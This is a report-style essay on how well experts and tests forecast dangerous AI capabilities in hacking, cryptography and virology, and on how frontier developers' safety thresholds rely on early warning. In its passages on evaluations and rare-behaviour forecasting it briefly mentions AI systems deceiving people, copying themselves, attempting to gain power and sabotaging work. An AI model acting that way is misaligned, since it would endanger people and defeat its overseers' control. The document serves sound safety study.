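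In May 2025, the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and said that skilled people would have to stay involved. "Unlikely" means a chance of roughly 25% to 35% on the scale that British intelligence analysts use.

The Zero Energy result makes this forecast look much less reliable, but it doesn't disprove it, because the forecast was about real attacks, where people may notice an intruder and respond. If such an attack happens, an analyst who gave it a 30% chance will not have been badly wrong. The NCSC also wrote in the same assessment that "Technical surprise is likely."

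Its other predictions have held up well. It predicted that AI's most important contribution would be finding and exploiting software flaws, and that there would be more attacks of familiar kinds rather than new kinds. By November 2026, major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

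The attacks took longer to arrive. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months, not years. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 22 September there was still no rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. On 24 November the NCSC, the UK's cyber agency, said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agency attributed their lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access.

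The June warning therefore came true in part within about three months. It was easier to make than the NCSC's 2025 forecast, because Mythos Preview had already shown the ability in April. The remaining question was how soon criminals would have something useful, which could be estimated from AISI's tests during 2026. AISI found that a leading model with downloadable weights trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking. Someone who knows what the best closed model can do today can use that gap to reasonably guess what almost anybody will be able to run next year.

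### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced a capability that outsiders had much less chance to anticipate. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use.

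Nobody seems to have published a dated forecast that AI would do this. The NCSC's 2025 assessment discusses flaws in code and configuration, which are mistakes people make when they write or set up software. A weakness in the mathematics is different, because even a program that follows the design perfectly will have it.

Much of cryptography relies on certain mathematical problems being hard, usually without proof that they are, and by October AI had solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. Someone who put those two facts together would have seen the danger to cryptography, though not which algorithms were at risk or when. Outsiders can't tell whether earlier models had come close, because the companies have published no record of failed or partial attempts. But two companies found weaknesses separately at about the same time, which suggests that the ability came from the general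 level of the models and not from one lucky run.

Cryptographers spent years developing the newer standards because they expected quantum computers to break the old ones. If those standards hold, they will also provide a defence against an attack that people did not foresee.

### A virology test that experts dated after 2030

The clearest forecast in biology is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Around the start of 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a language model would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The typical expert expected this after 2030.

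The institute then worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that had helped develop the test, to compare models with teams of experts. They found that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, already appeared to match the best team. The forecast was at least five years too late and proved wrong within months.

*Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 322 questions about practical problems in virology, many of them with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of the experts when compared on the same questions.

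This error differs from errors about the pace of progress. If a released model had an ability in April, models from the previous winter probably had much of it already, so the experts were misjudging the present as much as the future. SecureBio's results were not yet public, and someone who knows how much hands-on experience such questions require would naturally doubt that a language model could answer them. The experts might have corrected their forecast at once if they had seen scores from existing models.

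The mistake also affects the experts' estimates of risk. They put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if a model matched the top team. A model had already done so by the time the study appeared, so by their own figures the risk had risen fivefold. But they had probably been imagining the AI of the 2030s, with many other abilities. An expert who learns that a 2025 model passes the test could reasonably conclude that passing it indicates less risk than they had thought.

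There is a good case for that conclusion, since a score on written questions is several steps away from harm. The people who wrote the questions knew which details of a failed experiment mattered and included them. A novice may not notice those details, or may not know that anything has gone wrong. A correct answer also doesn't give anyone the manual skill, materials and equipment to act on it, or the intention to hurt people. The public version of a model may also refuse to help. To learn how much AI adds, researchers would have to give novices real laboratory work, let some use AI and others only the internet, and compare how far they get.

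The score still matters as a warning, because the test measures something close to the advice of an experienced colleague, which is one of the things a would-be attacker working alone lacks. AISI also found that models outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work, so the result was not a fluke of one set of questions.

### Forecasts made alongside the tests

The experts in the virology study had to estimate when a result would occur without a series of scores to work from. Google DeepMind took a different approach in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024). It tested its first Gemini models for four kinds of ability: persuading and deceiving people, attacking computers, spreading and maintaining copies of themselves, and reasoning about their own situation. The researchers found early signs of dangerous capabilities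 but no strong ones. They then commissioned professional forecasters to predict when models would do well on the same tests.

They could also measure how far a model was from success on a task it always failed. At each step, the model proposes several actions and an expert chooses the best one. Choosing among eight options provides log<sub>2</sub>(8), or 3 bits, of help. A model that finishes a task after five such choices has needed 15 bits, which suggests it would pick the same actions unaided about once in 2<sup>15</sup>, or 33,000, attempts. A later model that needs only 6 bits would succeed about once in 64 attempts. Neither model would pass an ordinary test with ten attempts, but a forecaster could see that the second was much closer. The figure is rough, since an expert may overlook a choice that would have led to success more easily.

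The forecasters expected models to reach high scores between 2025 and 2029, depending on the ability. For computer attacks, models almost certainly reached them in 2026, which fits the early part of that range. Phuong and colleagues tested this ability with puzzles in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any of AISI's expert-level puzzles of the same type before April 2025, but by April 2026 Mythos Preview was solving 73% of them.

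That is a better record than the virology experts', though a five-year range is easy to hit. The other abilities are harder to score. A model that can break into a simulated network has some of the skills it would need to spread copies of itself, but that doesn't show it could do the other things required, such as obtaining money and computers. Forecasts for 2028 or 2029 also can't be shown to be too early until those years have passed.

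Forecasters probably do better when they can see results on the test itself, which would explain the difference. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups predicted different things a year apart.

### Abilities that lie unused

A forecaster with good tests can still miss an ability that a model already has. Some users discovered step-by-step prompting soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but researchers did not study it widely until 2022. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported that a later version of GPT-3 solved 17.7% of one set of arithmetic word problems, and 78.7% when they added the sentence "Let's think step by step".

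The weights were identical in both cases. A chart of that model's scores would show a jump that training compute and loss could not explain.

In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues tried to measure such gains. They looked at techniques that developers apply after the main training run, including better prompts, tools such as web browsers, programs that let a model work in many steps, and ways of choosing the best of several answers. For each technique, they estimated the compute-equivalent gain, or how many times more training compute a model would need for the same improvement without the technique.

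Most of the techniques improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. When a technique required extra training, it usually took less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. If training compute grows fivefold a year, these gains equal one year and nearly two years of growth. A tester could therefore judge a model to be about a year short of a dangerous ability, and someone could then close that gap by finding a better way to use the same model.

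These figures come from particular benchmarks, and a technique that helps with mathematics may not help with hacking. Two techniques used together may also gain less than the product of their separate gains. Developers have since built many of these techniques into their models, so some of the room for improvement that existed in 2023 is gone.

AISI's results suggest that models had plenty of capability that its tests did not bring out. Models kept getting further into The Last Ones as AISI raised their budget to 100 million tokens, and AISI expected larger budgets to take them further. AISI limited its narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which makes the trend easier to read, but the resulting horizon badly underestimates the most a model could do. The Zero Energy runs used one setup, and AISI thinks that a better one, or a person guiding the model, could improve the results.

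### Behaviour too rare for testing

Testing can also miss rare behavior. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in response to one request in a million. A test with 10,000 requests has about a 1% chance of catching it. A service that handles 100 million requests a day will give dangerous help about 100 times daily.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict such cases from a much smaller test. They don't wait for the behaviour to occur. For each request, they estimate the probability p that the model would respond with it. If the behaviour is a particular piece of text, they can calculate p from the probabilities that the model gives to each token, even when p is far too small to observe by sampling. They then convert it to a score:

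ψ = −log(−log p)

Most requests have very low scores, and the danger comes from the few highest. The researchers use extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. It suggests that, among the highest scores, the share of requests scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

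The slope a is negative. Among n requests, the most dangerous one should be roughly at the level that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

For example, let p be the probability that a request produces the behaviour, and suppose that in a test the top 1% of requests have a p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. With natural logarithms, −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one-third. If the trend continues, it falls by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For the worst of a million requests it would be about 2.7, so that request would produce the behaviour about 6.5% of the time, even though the test would probably never have recorded an instance.

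Jones and colleagues checked forecasts of this kind for behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power. They could extrapolate to as many as 1,000 times more requests than they had tested. In their misuse experiments, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. With that accuracy, a developer can judge whether to expect a problem in the first week or not at all, but not how many times it will happen.

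The method assumes the public's requests will resemble those in the test, but people seeking dangerous help will not send typical requests, and they will share whatever works. It also covers only behaviours the developer has thought of, and it predicts what one finished model will do once it is widely used, not what the next model will be able to do. Within those limits, it is one of the few methods that can find a danger before anybody has seen an example.

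### How much notice the cases gave

The people who expected AI to develop dangerous abilities were right about the direction of progress, but most expected those abilities to arrive later than they did. The virology experts' forecasts were at least five years too late. AISI's staff expected Zero Energy to last, although they had better data than almost anyone and had already raised their forecasts several times. Only the forecasters who worked from Google DeepMind's tests seem to have been about right on hacking.

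These cases all involve abilities that arrived, so forecasts that predicted them too late are over-represented here too. A fair record would also include every dangerous ability that someone expected by now but no model has, and nobody keeps a full list of those. The NCSC's forecast slightly offsets this bias, because real attacks may still need skilled people to run them.

Where graded measures of hacking ability existed, they gave good early signs of what was coming. The average number of steps completed in The Last Ones showed that the first complete attack was getting closer, and Irregular's success rates show that GPT-5.6 Sol was already part of the way to GPT-6 Astra's level. But tests took too long to build. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, long enough for a capability that doubles every 4.7 months to slightly more than double. A range designed to be twice as hard as anything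 models could do when work on it began would have been out of date by the time it opened. To remain difficult for a year after opening, it would have had to be about twelve times as hard, and actual progress was faster than the trend.

The tests were more useful for predicting harm than forecasts were for predicting the test results. AISI reported the first complete attack on a simulated network in April 2026, the Five Eyes issued their alert in June, and AI-assisted attacks began to rise noticeably around September. Organisations that took the April result seriously had about five months to fix the familiar weaknesses that attackers later used. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) now urges them to act on the December result. If the 4-to-7-month gap between closed and open models holds, attackers could be running an open model as capable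 as GPT-6 Astra, without OpenAI's safeguards, by the spring or summer of 2027.

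## Safety rules that depend on early warning

Many AI developers have safety policies that rely on foreseeing a dangerous capability shortly before it arrives. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by late 2025. If a model crosses a capability threshold before its developer notices, the developer may have to choose between delaying the model and releasing it without the stronger safeguards that the threshold requires. Laws in California, New York and the European Union also draw on these policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance.

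### How large the margin has to be

A developer that wants warning has to choose four things:

- **A threshold.** One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- **A warning test**, which a model should trip before it reaches the threshold.
- **A safety margin**, the distance between the warning level and the threshold.
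- **An interval** between one round of tests and the next.

The margin has to cover how much capability can grow between tests. If capability doubles every d months and tests are T months apart, it can grow by a factor of 2<sup>T/d</sup> from one test to the next. With a doubling time of four months and a test every six, that factor is 2<sup>1.5</sup>, or about 2.8. If the threshold is a time horizon of 100 hours, the warning level has to be 35 hours or lower, because a model just under 35 hours today could reach about 100 by the next test.

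Even that leaves no time to respond. If the developer keeps improving the model while it spends three months preparing safeguards, the margin has to cover nine months.

| Doubling time | Margin for six months between tests | Margin with three more months to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.7 times | 2.2 times |
| 4 months | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |
| 2 months | 8 times | 23 times |

If testers also elicit only half of the capability that a skilled user could, every margin in the table has to double.

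This arithmetic works for time horizons because they have a unit. Nobody has a comparable unit for help with biological weapons, so developers set that margin by judgment.

### From compute steps to reports and releases

Anthropic (2023) published the first of these policies in September. It defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs, and committed the company to pausing training before a model's abilities exceeded what its security measures could handle. The company admitted that it was "building the airplane while flying it", because nobody had yet built the systems that the higher levels described. It defined only the next level in detail and promised to define each later one before it was needed.

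Anthropic's policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as additional training compute. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress, so that it would have notice before a model reached a threshold. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute, the shortest interval of the three.

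Tests triggered by a set increase in effective compute automatically become more frequent when progress speeds up, unlike tests on fixed dates. Suppose developers use three times as much compute each year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. A fourfold increase then takes about 7.6 months and a sixfold increase about 9.8. If progress doubles in speed, effective compute grows 81-fold a year and both intervals halve, even if nobody notices the change. With tests every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the old pace and ninefold at the new one.

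The rules in force in late 2026 rely less on compute. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after the company determines that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

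Anthropic now says it cannot specify in much detail beforehand which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy therefore puts more weight on written arguments that the risk is low. This is more honest than listing tests that will soon be too easy for models, but it makes it harder for outsiders to say that the company has broken its own rule.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the original mechanism most clearly. Below each of its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, it sets an "alert threshold" designed to flag that a model may reach the level before the next full assessment. The company makes that assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and decides case by case whether later versions need another. If progress becomes too fast for the margin, it may test more often or move the alert. If a model reaches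 the alert threshold but the company judges it still far from the critical level, the company may also reset the alert. This is sensible when the alert was too sensitive, but dangerous if a company does it repeatedly as models approach the critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the update but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

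OpenAI's equivalent is the second version of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, which has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI planned to run automated tests frequently and check the results with slower expert investigations.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

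In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI that automates AI research, before observing that capability in any current model. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Otherwise, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the baseline rate, it must be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

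Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the wording of three versions of Anthropic's IPO filing. On 26 October the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but that this assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

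People who tried to measure the acceleration disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had seen the private version, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97 and thought it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. After METR published its own estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up since October 2025, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

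No available method is precise enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Whether the company has crossed the threshold also depends on the baseline, which Anthropic defines partly as the fastest progress it has seen without significant help from AI over at least three generations of models. If AI was already helping significantly in 2025, that year does not belong in the baseline. The baseline would then probably be slower, and the company would have crossed the threshold earlier.

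A forecast can trigger a safety rule before the harm is possible, but faster progress can be measured only after the research that caused it. How early to act depends on how the harm compares with the burden of safeguards. If the harm from the capability arriving without safeguards would be 20 times the burden of having them, they are worth starting as soon as the chance of arrival before the next test exceeds 5%. A developer that waits for a clear measurement acts as though that chance had to be close to 100%.

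The drawback is that forecasts are harder to check. The filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and Zinner points out that METR had to leave Anthropic's forecasts for future models out of its public assessment. Outsiders therefore cannot score the forecast as they could a dated prediction. A company could also avoid crossing its own threshold by forecasting less acceleration. To its credit, Anthropic did the opposite here, but a rule should not depend on companies choosing to do so.

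Developers can also act when they cannot rule out a capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to keep a model's existing safeguards if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's capability thresholds. That month the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. This approach requires neither a forecast nor proof of danger, but it will produce false alarms, and more of them as tests become less informative.

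Meeting the research threshold mainly commits Anthropic to monitoring its work more closely. Its plans include keeping logs of all critical development work, using AI to search them for security threats, attempting ambitious security research, and submitting its reports to outside review. None of this requires the company to stop training. Its more demanding recommendations, such as protecting models from well-resourced states, apply to the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following them alone.

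### Forecasts for a regulator

The EU goes further by asking developers to estimate when their models might pose greater risks. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Signatories divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use surveys and pooled forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

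Asking for a distribution is wise because the trends have been so unstable that a single date would look more certain than it is. Early in 2026, AISI's November trend implied that a developer would have models with four times the time horizon in hacking in 16 months, while its February trend implied a little over nine months. The next models exceeded both trends.

The duty would be more useful if people could later compare the forecasts with what happened. Companies give their full safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office but need not publish them in full, so for now only the regulator can make that comparison.

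### Whether short-range foresight is enough

Threshold rules are one answer to the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government or company decides now what it will do, but takes on most of the burden only when evidence appears. It needs to judge only whether the next model or two might be dangerous, which is much easier than predicting whether human-level AI will arrive in 2028 or 2048. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method would have given roughly five to eleven months of notice on its four benchmarks, or about one or two test intervals.

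The rules also keep precautions in proportion to what a model can do. A developer whose models are far from a threshold can release them without adding safeguards against capabilities they don't have. People who disagree about long-run risk can still agree on what should happen if a particular test comes out badly.

Each part of the mechanism has already failed somewhere. AISI's narrow hacking tests became too easy to measure the best models, and a test that every new model passes can't show how capable the next one will be. Better prompts and tools can improve a model that testers have already cleared by more than a year's growth in compute would, without a new training run to trigger another test. Anthropic allowed for some of this in 2023 by counting any ability that a developer could bring out with further techniques costing less than 1% of the training budget. But testers can apply only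 the techniques they know, and faster progress uses up whatever margin remains.

Thresholds also cover only the dangers someone has listed. Anthropic's 2026 policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage by AI systems and one for automated research. None is specifically about cyberattacks, though Google DeepMind has a threshold for them.

A warning is useful only if the developer acts on it. Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped that unconditional promise in the policy it introduced in February 2026. The company argues that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises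 on which many people had based important decisions. Anthropic's argument about competition is serious, but it could have made the same argument in 2023, and a commitment that lapses when rivals catch up gives the least protection when competition is most intense.

### What to use instead, or as well

Supporters of thresholds mostly want more of them, placed earlier. Anthropic suggests adding lower or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger lighter safeguards. Google DeepMind has begun to do this with its Tracked Capability Levels, which cover significant risks below the critical level. Anthropic also thinks that outside bodies, ideally with authority over every leading company, would be the best judges of whether a developer's safety case is adequate. That would address competitive pressure as well as the problem of companies grading themselves.

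Another option is to regulate inputs. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and a developer knows before training begins whether a model will cross that threshold. Applying the threshold doesn't require eliciting the model's capabilities, and it can't saturate as a benchmark can. But it goes out of date as algorithms improve. At the rates of progress that Bengio and colleagues cite, after two years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with 4 to 36 times less compute, and the presumption would not apply.

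People who doubt that warnings will come in time favour measures that work without them. Narayanan would rather tighten controls on dangerous biological materials, which helps whether an attacker gets advice from a model or a textbook. Mowshowitz thinks governments could stop the leading laboratories, or the laboratories could choose to stop. A halt would not depend on predicting which model will be dangerous, but it would sacrifice far more if the danger turned out to be remote. Whoever ordered it would also eventually have to use many of the same tests to decide when training could resume.
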